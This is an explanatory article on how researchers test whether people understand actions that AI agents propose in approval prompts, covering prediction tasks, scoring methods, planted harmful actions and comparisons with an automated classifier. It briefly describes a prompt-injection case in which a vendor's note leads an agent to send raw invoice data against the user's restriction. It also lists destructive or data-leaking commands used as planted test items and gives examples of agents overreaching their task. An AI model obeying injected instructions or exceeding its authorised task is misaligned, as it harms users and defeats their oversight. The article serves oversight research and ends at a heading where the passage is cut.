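# How studies measure whether people understand the actions an AI agent proposes

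## What does it mean to understand an action an agent proposes?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as sending mail, editing files or running commands. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, adds in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* that agents act with some autonomy and adapt as their inputs change. Most current agents run on a large language model, the program behind chatbots, which chooses each step based on the user's written request and the results of earlier steps. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) mention agents that schedule meetings, book flights and buy groceries. They also note that an agent that shops can leak a credit card number, and one that runs code can overwrite a user's family photos.

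Many agents therefore stop before some steps and ask the user for approval. A proposed action is a specific step that the agent is ready to take but has not yet taken. An approval prompt is the message that shows the user the proposed action, with options to allow or refuse it. According to OpenAI, the prompt in ChatGPT is a card that describes the app and the action, with choices such as "Deny", "Allow once" and "Always allow". The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny the use of a tool, but leaves the form of the prompt to each application.

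AI agents differ in when they ask for permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission setting covered, while the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking when set to "Needs approval". In Claude Code, a coding agent, an automated check now replaces most prompts by default on several subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). When a prompt does appear, its usefulness depends on whether the user can tell what the action will do.

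### The shared-folder example

Suppose a user asks an agent to send one file, the quarterly budget, to a colleague. The agent finds the budget in a folder named Finance, which also holds the payroll with everyone's salary. It shows an approval prompt to share the folder "Finance" with "anyone with the link", and the user clicks "Allow".

The case is invented, but Google Drive does have an "anyone with the link" setting. It lets anyone who has the link use the file without signing in, according to Google's help pages. Sharing a folder this way gives the same access to every file and subfolder inside and, according to Google, to files added later.

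That one click could reflect four things. The user may have read the prompt, which takes only enough attention to notice that it says "folder" where the request was for a file, and "anyone" where the request named a colleague. The user may also have known the immediate effect, which is that anyone with the link can now open the payroll. Knowing this takes more than reading, because the user needs to know how the setting works and what else is in the folder.

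Foreseeing the further effects is harder still. The colleague may forward the link, and people who can view a file can by default download it, so a copy may survive after the user switches the link off. Next month's payroll will also be shared as soon as somebody saves it to the folder. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) classified such effects through workshops with 12 experts on AI and user interfaces. Their classification separates effects on the user from effects on other people, and immediate effects from lasting ones that may go unnoticed at first. It also treats reversibility as a matter of degree. For example, a messaging app may let the sender retract a message for only two minutes, and undoing an action can leave traces such as a confirmation email. Switching off the link to the Finance folder restores the old setting, but a colleague who has seen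 the salaries will still know them.

The last of the four is wanting the result. In a firm of two people who set the salaries together, the user might understand everything about the link and still be happy to click "Allow". Another user might refuse without considering what is in the folder, because they never share folders by link. In a similar case from Michael and Roesner, a rule that let an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would frustrate a user who books through a small specialist agency, and would be too loose for a user who never wants to send them. These users have different preferences but may understand the proposed action equally well.

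Approval rates are weak evidence of whether users understand the actions an agent proposes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Users who never read the prompts could produce a rate like that, and so could careful users if nearly all the proposed actions were harmless.

### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

Psychologists and engineers drew these distinctions long before AI agents existed. In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and other operators of fast-changing systems, described three levels of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Perceiving is taking in the relevant elements, comprehending is working out what they mean together in light of one's goals, and projecting is anticipating what will happen next. A user who perceives the folder prompt notices "folder" and "anyone with the link". A user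 who comprehends it knows that approving it will open the payroll to anyone with the link, which the task didn't require. A user who projects expects that people may forward the link and that next month's file will be shared too.

Endsley's levels don't fit approval prompts exactly. The action hasn't happened yet when the prompt appears, so comprehending even its immediate effect takes some projection. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, based an approval prompt partly on Endsley's theory. They intended one feature, a plain statement of the action's consequence, to support both comprehension and projection. None of the levels covers preference. Endsley separated decisions from awareness because a person can see a situation correctly and choose badly, or misread it and choose well by luck.

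Comprehending a proposed action means being able to say correctly what it would change, for whom, and whether that fits the task the agent was given. This definition is broader than Endsley's middle level because it includes foreseeable further effects. It does not include preference, since a user can correctly say that sharing the whole folder goes beyond the request and still decide to accept it.

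Research on phone permissions shows why studies should measure attention separately from comprehension. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android phones then displayed before installing an app. They used an existing model in which a person has to notice a warning, understand it, believe it, care about it and act on it, and a failure at any step makes the later steps irrelevant. In their internet survey of 308 Android users, 17% had paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 3% answered all three comprehension questions correctly. A more conspicuous screen might get more people to pay attention, but it would do little for those who misunderstand what they read. The 3% figure is a strict measure because it counts only perfect scores, and the questions included fine distinctions, such as that permission to read a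 calendar does not cover editing it. In a laboratory study with 25 participants, Felt and colleagues judged 24% to have competent but imperfect comprehension.

### Facts that the prompt does not show

Whether clicking "Allow" is a mistake in the shared-folder example depends on things outside the prompt, which would be worded the same in each of the following cases. If the folder held only the budget and some old press releases, the click would be careless but probably harmless. If the agent had moved the payroll elsewhere two steps earlier, the payroll would be safe. If the user had asked the agent to publish the whole folder, the agent would be proposing what the user asked for.

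Hossain and colleagues describe a case in which every visible detail of a proposed action looks fine. A user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent opens a vendor's note containing an attacker's instructions, which lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice rows, but sending it would break the user's restriction.

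They write the verdict on a proposed action as V(P, S, a), where P is what the user authorised, S is the state left by the earlier steps, and a is the action. An ordinary prompt shows only a, often in a few words, so the user has to remember P and S. The verdict can be "allowed", "violation" or, when the record of earlier steps has gaps, "unknown". When it is "unknown", researchers may have no correct answer to mark a participant's answer against.

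Their experiment, which compared four versions of the prompt with 20 participants each, gives some idea of how much the missing facts matter. Participants who saw only a short description of the action scored 57.1% on comprehension. Those who also saw its exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of the earlier steps scored 76.7%. The groups were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the direction is what one would expect because most of the harmful actions in the study were harmful only in light of earlier steps. Participants who never saw those steps had little basis for recognizing the harm, so their wrong answers were due at least as much to the prompt as to the participants themselves.

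Permission to take an action also doesn't show that the user intended it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The user in the folder example may have let the agent change sharing settings last week for another job, without intending anything like this. One interviewee described approving an action with one expectation and then seeing the agent do something different. A researcher therefore also needs to establish whether the action the prompt describes is the one that would run.

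Before a study can mark anyone right or wrong, the researcher has to decide what the folder contains, what the agent has already done and what the user asked for, and then work out the correct answer from those facts. Researchers can get the answer wrong even for a simple quiz. Felt and colleagues asked what Android's camera permission lets an app do. The permission covers taking new photographs and videos but not access to the photo library, so "view the library" looks like a wrong answer. The researchers later discovered that every app on the phones of that time could view and edit the library without any permission, which the permission screen did not mention. The correct response was therefore to tick all four options.

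Assigning the task also keeps participants' own preferences from affecting how their answers are scored. Researchers can tell participants that the user wants to share one file with one colleague, then count approval of the folder link as an error, even if participants would accept such a link at work. In ordinary use, the user has no written restriction to follow, so an observer who sees the click has to guess what the user wanted.

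The researcher also chooses the base rate, which is the share of proposed actions that are harmful. Hossain and colleagues set it at one half, giving each participant six harmful and six harmless actions, and they caution that real deployments will not have that even split.

### What a study can observe

Researchers cannot observe comprehension directly. A study can record what people predict and decide, how they explain themselves, how they rate their own understanding, how long they take and where they look. Researchers infer comprehension from some of these measures, and each can mislead in a different way.

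Self-ratings are the easiest to collect. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, although almost half of the interviewees in the same project described their understanding as partial or absent. The survey did not test this belief against any particular action, so the 73.0% figure measures confidence. Answers about habits have the same weakness. Of those who answered the questions on permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, but a person who skims may also believe they read carefully.

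Time and gaze are harder to embellish, but they mostly measure attention. An eye tracker can show that the user looked at the words "anyone with the link" for two seconds, but not what the user took them to mean. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model, yet did not review it more thoroughly overall. A long pause before clicking may come from careful thought, confusion or a long prompt.

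Decisions have the most obvious practical importance, since the click determines whether the payroll is leaked. They also make attention, comprehension and preference hardest to distinguish. A participant who refuses everything will stop every harmful action without understanding any of them, so a study has to count refusals of harmless actions as well. Explanations help to distinguish the cases, because someone might refuse by saying "The payroll is in there" or "I never share folders", and only the first reason shows any knowledge of the action's effect. However, people can think of a good reason after they have decided, especially when a researcher's question hints at one.

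A researcher can ask users to predict what an action will do, then check their predictions against what it does. The researcher might ask the user in the folder example, before they click, who will be able to open which files. The answer "My colleague, the budget" is wrong whether or not the user then clicks "Allow". Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* examined a related technique, in which the researcher briefly halts a simulation and asks the operators what they know about the situation. Two studies in that paper indicated that the interruptions were not intrusive. It is less clear whether the same is true for approval prompts. A pilot in a simulator is already watching the instruments, but a user busy with another task may only glance at the prompt. Asking that user who will be able to open the folder gives them a reason to go back and read the words "anyone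 with the link".

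## How can a study ask people to predict what an action will do?

In a prediction task, participants say what an action will do before they see the result. Asking the question takes a few seconds, and researchers spend most of their effort finding the correct answer beforehand.

### Working out the correct answer

If most actions in a study do what the user requested, a participant can predict most outcomes correctly by assuming that they all do, without reading any prompts. Researchers can prevent this by including equal numbers of actions that follow the request and actions that depart from it. In the folder example, they could pair the public link with an action that shares only the budget, and only with the colleague.

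Next, the researcher fixes the state of the files and accounts. Every participant should get the same Finance folder, with the same contents and the same people having access. An action's effect can also depend on wider conditions, which Zhang and colleagues call statefulness, as when a bank login from a foreign country triggers extra security checks. If the user's employer blocked public links, the agent's attempt to share the folder would fail, so participants would need to know about the block before answering.

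The researcher then runs the action in a copy of the accounts and compares the sharing settings before and after. Opening the payroll from a signed-out browser would confirm that the link works for strangers. Saving a new file to the copied folder and trying the link again would test whether it also opens next month's payroll. Running the action can also reveal effects that a permission's description leaves out, such as the access to photo libraries that Felt and colleagues discovered only after writing their question about the camera.

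Some consequences depend on other people. A copy can't show whether the colleague will forward the link, so the researcher can instead ask whether someone who received a forwarded link could open the payroll. Felt and colleagues likewise asked laboratory participants whether an app could send text messages without their knowledge. If participants asked for clarification, the interviewers explained that they meant what the app was able to do, not what it did.

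Participants then see the prompt and make their predictions. It makes sense to hide the outcomes until the end of the session, because someone who has just learned that one link exposed a whole folder will probably be better at predicting what the next link will do.

### Free text and multiple choice

The most open format is a question such as "What will change if you click 'Allow', and for whom?" In the folder example, researchers could give one point for each of these facts a participant mentions: the link covers the whole folder, anyone who has it can get in, the payroll is inside, and later files will be shared too. Free-text answers show what participants think of without help, but short ones are hard to mark. Someone who writes "my colleague gets the folder" may not know about the payroll, or may think it too obvious to mention.

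A marking scheme should also record the kind of error. Felt and colleagues asked their 25 laboratory participants to read aloud and explain the permissions of an app on their own phones. Graders marked the descriptions as correct, incomplete, wrong or "overly broad", meaning that they described more access than the app had. On average, 39% of a participant's descriptions were correct. Descriptions were overly broad 29% of the time, nearly always because the participant relied on the large category heading above the permission. In the folder example, a user who thinks the link opens the entire drive is wrong, and so is a user who thinks it works only for the colleague, but only the second is likely to leak the payroll by mistake.

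Multiple choice is quicker to mark than free text, but the quality of the test depends on the wrong options. For "Who will be able to open the payroll?", the correct option is "anyone who has the link". The wrong options could be "nobody new, because I only asked to share the budget", "only my colleague" and "only people signed in to a company account". Each matches a plausible misunderstanding, and researchers can find other misunderstandings by giving a few people the free-text version first.

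A wrong option that hardly anyone believes does little to separate people who understand a permission from people who don't. In the Android quiz, only 4.9% of respondents believed that an app with permission to keep the phone awake could delete their contacts. A wrong option for the permission to place phone calls was more believable. The permission appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 31.8% ticked "Charge purchases to your credit card", almost as many as the 35.3% who ticked "Place phone calls".

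Some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a share k of participants know the answer, while the rest choose at random and are right with probability g. The share of correct answers is p = k + (1 − k)g, which rearranges to k = (p − g)/(1 − g). With four options, g is 0.25, so a score of 57% implies that (0.57 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 43%, of participants knew the answer. This correction requires knowing the number of options. Hossain and colleagues do not describe their comprehension questions, so readers cannot correct the 57.1% they report for an ordinary prompt.

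The formula also assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, but options built from misconceptions are meant to attract those people. If most of them pick "only my colleague", fewer than a quarter will get the right answer by luck, and the correction will subtract too much. The corrected score can even be negative. It is therefore worth also reporting the raw score and how many people chose each wrong option.

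Felt and colleagues let respondents tick any combination of four options, which lowers the chance of a perfect random guess to 1 in 16. Respondents got 21% of the questions completely right, and 8 of the 302 who answered three questions got all three, which is the 3% in the study's headline result. Five permissions came up often enough in both the quiz and the laboratory interviews to allow a rough comparison of the two formats:

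| Permission | Completely correct in the quiz | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Full Internet access | 11% of 109 people | 68% of 22 people |
| Prevent phone from sleeping | 33% of 81 | 54% of 11 |
| Modify/delete SD card contents | 15% of 92 | 47% of 17 |
| Read contact data | 13% of 86 | 0% of 11 |
| Read phone state and identity | 5% of 85 | 0% of 20 |

The laboratory groups were small and their participants saw a familiar app, so the format is not the only difference. Still, the gap for Internet access is very large. The quiz required people to tick both "Load advertisements" and "Send information to the application's server", but a person can explain Internet access well without thinking of advertisements. Readers therefore need the questions and the marking rule to interpret a figure such as "21% understood".

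### Checklists and probabilities

A checklist of possible effects lets a study give partial credit for incomplete answers. Zhang and colleagues' classification is useful for writing the items because it includes effects on other people and effects that are hard to reverse. For the folder, five true items might be that the colleague can open the budget, that the colleague can open the payroll, that a stranger with the link can open the payroll, that files added later will be shared, and that a downloaded copy will remain after the user turns off the link. Three false items might be that the link stops working after one use, that it opens other folders, and that it works only for the colleague.

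Two numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of ticked items that are true, and recall is the share of true items that the participant ticked. Someone who ticks three true items and one false one has a precision of 3/4, or 75%, and a recall of 3/5, or 60%. Ticking all eight would give perfect recall but a precision of 5/8, about 63%. In the Android quiz, 17% of answers contained only some of the correct choices, which lowers recall, and 15% included extra incorrect ones, which lowers precision. Neither number reflects how serious an error is, so missing the payroll counts the same as missing the downloaded copy unless the researcher decides in advance to weight the items.

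A checklist also gives hints. Many users who would never have thought of next month's payroll will tick it when they see it listed. Recall is therefore likely to be higher on a checklist than it would be if the same people answered in free text.

Researchers can distinguish a confident mistake from a guess, which none of these formats does, by asking for a probability, such as "How likely is it that somebody outside the company could open the payroll with this link?" They already know the answer from running the action in the copied accounts, so the probability expresses only the participant's uncertainty. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the effect occurs, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Since the link does work for outsiders, an answer of 90% scores (0.9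 − 1)² = 0.01, 50% scores 0.25, and 10% scores 0.81.

Squaring the error gives participants a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes that an effect has probability q but states r. Their expected score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which equals (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on r, so their expected score is lowest when they state r = q.

A Brier score reflects both how much people know and how well they judge their own knowledge. Hossain and colleagues used it to score participants' confidence, and it improved from 0.210 with an ordinary prompt to 0.143 with a display that stated the action's consequence. Much of the improvement could be due to better decisions. The group with the ordinary prompt was right 68.3% of the time and would have scored 0.217 by always stating a confidence of 68.3%. The other group was right 80.8% of the time and would have scored 0.155 by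 always stating 80.8%. Both figures are close to the actual scores, so participants' confidence may have carried little information about which of their decisions were right.

### Changing one detail

A participant can give the right answer for a bad reason. A person who thinks all sharing is public will correctly predict that strangers can open the folder. A researcher can expose this with a counterfactual question, by changing one argument of the action (a detail the agent fills in) and asking again. If the agent shared the same folder with the colleague's account instead of "anyone with the link", could a stranger with the link still open the payroll? If it kept the link but shared only the budget file, could anyone new open the payroll? The researcher runs each version in a copy, as before.

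This format comes from research on explanations of AI models. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. One model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another estimated from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

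In the "forward" test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the case. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

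Hase and Bansal took several precautions that would suit a study of agents. In the forward test, participants saw explanations for different examples from the ones they had to predict, so they could not copy the answer from an explanation. Participants had to answer every item, and half of the edits left the model's output unchanged. Hase and Bansal also balanced cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so that participants couldn't succeed by giving the true answer and assuming that the model agreed. A user who assumes that an agent does what it was asked to do takes a similar shortcut.

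Without explanations, participants predicted 63% of the edited cases correctly, or about 26% after correcting for guessing between the two possible outputs. Most explanations made no clear difference. LIME, a method that lists the words or facts that most affected an output, raised accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points (margin of error about 9). A method that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by nearly 10 points, with a similar margin. These were the only two significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Participants predicted the same cases twice, so practice could also have helped, but its effect was probably small, since several methods brought almost no gain.

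Participants also rated whether each explanation showed them why the system had reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. On the film reviews, a one-point higher rating went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal note that this does not rule out a relationship, but it is a good reason not to replace a prediction task with a question about whether the prompt was clear.

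Later work found more benefit from explanations written by language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes/no question, a "robot's" answer and a changed version of the question, and asked how the robot would answer the changed version. They used 50 original questions with seven changed versions each, and told participants to predict the robot's answer instead of giving their own. A study of agents needs a similar instruction, because "Who will be able to open the payroll?" is easy to confuse with "Who should be able to?"

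Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models in Hong and Roth's study, but the size of the gain depended on how the researchers had changed the question. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries but left much room for improvement with its medical suggestions. They suspect that the method suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. That could be a problem for approval prompts, since reasoning about the Finance folder won't show a user what an unfamiliar sharing setting does.

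### Few studies of agents use prediction

Researchers have rarely applied these methods to the actions of AI agents. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have asked people to predict the effects of an agent's proposed action and then checked their predictions against what happened when the action was run.

Some recent studies have people make similar predictions, though not about the effects of a proposed action. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched a scripted agent move around a grid and predicted its next five moves. This measures whether they can tell what the agent will do next, whereas an approval prompt already shows the next action and leaves the user to work out its effects. *Neural Transparency* (2025) measured predictions about a chatbot's traits. Its 80 participants wrote instructions for a companion chatbot and predicted, on scales from 0 to 10,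 how strongly it would show each of eight traits.

*AgentGUI* (2026) asked eight participants questions about agent runs that had already finished, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. They got 93% right with a new interface and 80% with an existing one. They could look up what had happened, which a person facing an approval prompt can't do.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants dealt with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Afterwards, they rated how clearly they had understood what each decision allowed, and marked each executed action as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". "Not what I wanted" could mean the participant had misjudged the action or had changed their mind on seeing it in a list. Asking participants to predict what each action would do before they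 made a decision would have helped distinguish these cases.

Arguments for better prompts often rely on people being bad at predicting what an action will do. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) argues that approving actions one at a time forces users to simulate the long-term effects in their heads, which it describes as demanding and often inaccurate. It proposes letting users explore simulated outcomes before deciding. The paper is a perspective piece and reports no experiment, but a prediction task could test the claim directly. Researchers who run the action on a copy of the accounts to get the correct answers could also use that copy to produce the simulation shown to users.

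Language models are doubtful substitutes for people in these studies, though they would be cheaper. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five models predicted how another model would respond to altered inputs. Explanations from a model trained to explain itself helped the weaker predictors and misled the stronger ones. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models can make these predictions without using the explanations. A model with prior information about link sharing could therefore predict correctly even if the prompt would make no sense to an office worker.

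### Stopping the task to ask

Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators have asked prediction questions for decades. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers stop a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the screens, and ask questions, some of them about the near future (Endsley, in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, edited by Garland and Endsley, 1995). Most of the correct answers come from the simulator's records. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour for an aircraft's speed, and a question left blank counts as wrong.

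Collier and Follesø, in the Garland and Endsley volume, describe a version for nuclear control rooms that is especially close to a prediction task. Operators answer questions about the past, present and future of each of 35 measurements, such as the level in a pressure vessel. For the future questions, they say whether a measurement will rise, fall or stay the same over the next few minutes, and the researchers check the answer against the simulator's log. In one study with few data points, scores on questions about the present and the future showed no significant correlation. This is weak evidence, but it suggests scoring an action's immediate and later effects separately.

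The main objection to using this method for approval prompts is that the question makes people read more carefully. The prediction score then measures what people can work out when they try, and an ordinary user may understand much less.

Endsley tested a similar worry with six former military fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated combat missions. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew they would not be questioned. In another third, they were warned that the simulation might stop for questions, and it did. In the rest, they were warned but the simulation did not stop. The number of enemy aircraft they shot down did not differ significantly between these conditions, nor did the number of times they were shot down. This is reassuring about flying performance, but six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, and these outcomes don't show whether the pilots watched their instruments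 differently. Other experimenters varied the pausing and the blanking of screens separately and found that both affected awareness and workload.

Endsley also warned that people shift their attention to whatever they expect questions about, and recommended drawing questions at random from everything an operator needs to know. That works for a pilot, who can't prepare for questions about dozens of things. But an approval prompt may contain only an action, a file and a recipient. A participant who expects a question can prepare by reading the whole prompt, which ordinary users may not do.

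Earlier questions can also influence later answers. In Felt and colleagues' survey, 56.7% of respondents said they had at some point decided against installing an app because of its permissions. They had just taken the permission quiz, which the researchers suspected made them more likely to say yes. In the laboratory, where interviewers asked for details, only 20% could describe such a case. The quiz can't explain the whole difference, since people tend to over-report caution and "yes" was the first option listed. The laboratory study used a safer order, in which participants installed an app before the interviewers raised permissions or privacy. By contrast, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) deliberately asked participants about their privacy concerns first, which could have made them more cautious in the permission decisions that followed.

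Asking people to predict an outcome can change their decision, so researchers usually use separate groups. They randomly assign some participants to approve or refuse actions without mentioning prediction, and others to predict each outcome before deciding. Suppose 60% of the approval-only group allow the folder link, compared with 35% of the group that predicts first. The prediction question then lowered approval by an estimated 25 percentage points, and the 60% is the better estimate of how often people would allow the link in ordinary use.

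With separate groups, though, the researcher no longer knows what any particular person in the approval-only group understood, so the comparison has to be between actions. If the prediction group often overlooks the payroll but rarely misjudges who will receive an email, and the approval-only group wrongly allows the folder link far more often than a misaddressed email, poor comprehension is a plausible explanation. But people may also care less about folders than about emails. To connect understanding and decisions in the same person, the researcher can ask a single surprise question after the last decision, with the prompt hidden. The question can't affect any decision, but a wrong answer may mean only that the participant has forgotten what the prompt said.

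## How do researchers test people with planted harmful actions?

Asking people questions about an action can make them read more carefully than usual. Researchers can instead insert a harmful or unauthorised action, called a planted action, among ordinary ones and see whether people refuse it. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that people refuse, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless, wanted actions that they refuse.

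### Choosing a harm and a harmless twin

The catch rate depends heavily on which harmful actions researchers plant. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 plays, players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. They missed 35.0% of the commands that exceeded the agent's task, such as one that displays the user's login keys for a cloud service. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary work, because players knew to look for threats and about a third of the commands were threats.

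The choice of harm also affects what people have to understand. Players most often missed "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. This command runs whatever script the project's files list under the name "analyze", and only the log above the prompt showed that the script would send a report to an outside server. Players missed the three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other commands that could leak data or run an attacker's code. A script like this one tests whether people have followed the agent's earlier steps, while a plainly destructive command mostly tests whether they read the prompt.

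Each planted action also needs a harmless twin that looks much the same. In the folder example, the planted action is the public link to the Finance folder. For the twin, the user could ask the agent to publish a folder of press releases, and the agent would propose sharing the folder "Press" with "anyone with the link". Someone who refuses every public link will refuse both actions, while someone who understands them will refuse only the first, unless they have some other reason to object.

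The game shows why twins are necessary. Players blocked "rm -rf dist/" 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the project can generate again. "rm -rf" deletes a folder without asking for confirmation, and many players probably reacted to it without considering what it would delete. According to scalex.dev, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

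### Agreeing on which actions are harmful

The people who write the planted actions are poor judges of whether those actions are harmful, because they already know the intended answer. Researchers get better labels by showing the task, the earlier steps and the proposed action to several people who did not write them, and having each person label the action independently. They can then drop or rewrite any action on which these judges disagree.

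The percentage of actions on which two judges agree can overstate their agreement, because some of it happens by chance. Suppose they label 40 actions and agree on 36, or 90%. If each judge calls half of the actions harmful, they would agree on about half by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this as the formula in the previous section corrects for lucky guesses: (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

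Judges would probably have disputed at least one action in the game. The command "cat ~/.zshrc" displays a settings file where some developers keep passwords and others keep nothing secret. The game counted it as a threat, and 45.9% of players approved it. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have correctly judged that the command would be safe on their own computers. Researchers could remove this ambiguity by telling participants what the file contains.

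Counting one debatable action as harmful can noticeably change a study's result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 participants approved or refused every action of an agent handling email and a trip. They refused about 60% of the seven actions that went beyond the task. Only 20.6% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88.2% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The task didn't ask for the call, but many travellers would be happy for an agent to make it. Without the call, the refusal rate would be about 68%.

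That study gave each person several planted actions among 11 required ones, so it also provides a false refusal rate. The same participants let 94.1% of the required actions go ahead, so they wrongly refused 5.9%.

### Hiding the planted action and keeping it harmless

Participants need a task other than looking for harmful actions. A researcher might ask them to finish a budget report with an agent's help, and have the agent propose the folder link along the way. The planted action should appear at a point where a real agent might propose it, and its position should vary between participants. The policy study presented its 18 actions in two orders so that the harmful ones did not cluster at the end.

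Researchers have several ways to keep a planted action from doing damage. They can simulate the whole agent, with no real accounts behind it, as in the policy study. They can also run a working agent in an isolated environment or show participants a recording. Another option is to leave a working agent unchanged and alter only the words on the prompt, so that clicking "Allow" runs the original, harmless command. This last method takes little work, but the displayed command may not fit what the agent has just been doing, which could make it easier to spot or make it look like a glitch.

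The software then records what the participant does and when. Besides allowing or refusing an action, people may ask the agent a question, approve the action and then undo it, or abandon the task. The software has to record these responses too, and researchers have to decide before the study how to count each one. They should also record the prompts that came before, since people may give their fifth prompt and their sixtieth very different amounts of attention.

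The last step is a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants about the planted action and why they hid it. Participants who approved it should learn that nothing was leaked or deleted. Researchers can also ask participants why they approved or refused, as long as they answer before they hear the explanation.

### One dangerous command per person

In the largest of these experiments, each of 1,053 people saw one planted action. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, published the experiment in August 2026. The company hired testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only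 the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

The testers refused the command 143 times, which is a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic compared this with auto mode, Claude Code's automated check. Its classifier, a language model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

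| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier rejected would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. Some of them may have been less obviously dangerous, or not very dangerous. This is hard to assess because Anthropic does not report who judged the commands or how many distinct commands it used.

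With this many testers, chance has only a small effect on the 13.6%. If p is the share who refused and n is the number of testers, an approximate 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is 0.136 ± 0.021, or 11.5% to 15.7%. Wilson's method, which is usually more accurate, gives 11.6% to 15.8%. The interval accounts only for chance in which testers took part. Different commands or a different group of people could produce a catch rate well outside it. Anthropic describes the participants as developers in its chart of the result, but gives no details of their experience with coding agents.

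When each person sees only one planted action, no earlier dangerous command can put them on guard. But the result can't show whether every tester had about a one in seven chance of refusing, or whether one tester in seven would refuse such a command every time and the rest never would. Researchers would need several planted actions per person to tell these apart. The first possibility would suggest improving the prompt for everyone, while the second would suggest finding out what the careful testers do differently.

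Researchers also can't measure a false refusal rate from a single harmful command. They could have measured it from the ordinary prompts in the same sessions by checking that those prompts were harmless and counting the refusals, but Anthropic reports no such figure for the testers. The 13.6% may therefore include people who refused many prompts for reasons unrelated to danger. There can't be many such people when the catch rate is this low, so the missing figure matters less than it would if testers had refused 80% of the commands.

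The missing figure matters more for the comparison with the classifier, because a program can reach 89% by blocking a lot of ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, suggests that this one did not. In a set of 10,000 real actions from the company's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though with so few actions the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These figures come from different actions and an earlier version of the classifier, so they don't give a false refusal rate for the experiment with testers. The article also warns against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

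### Did the testers get tired?

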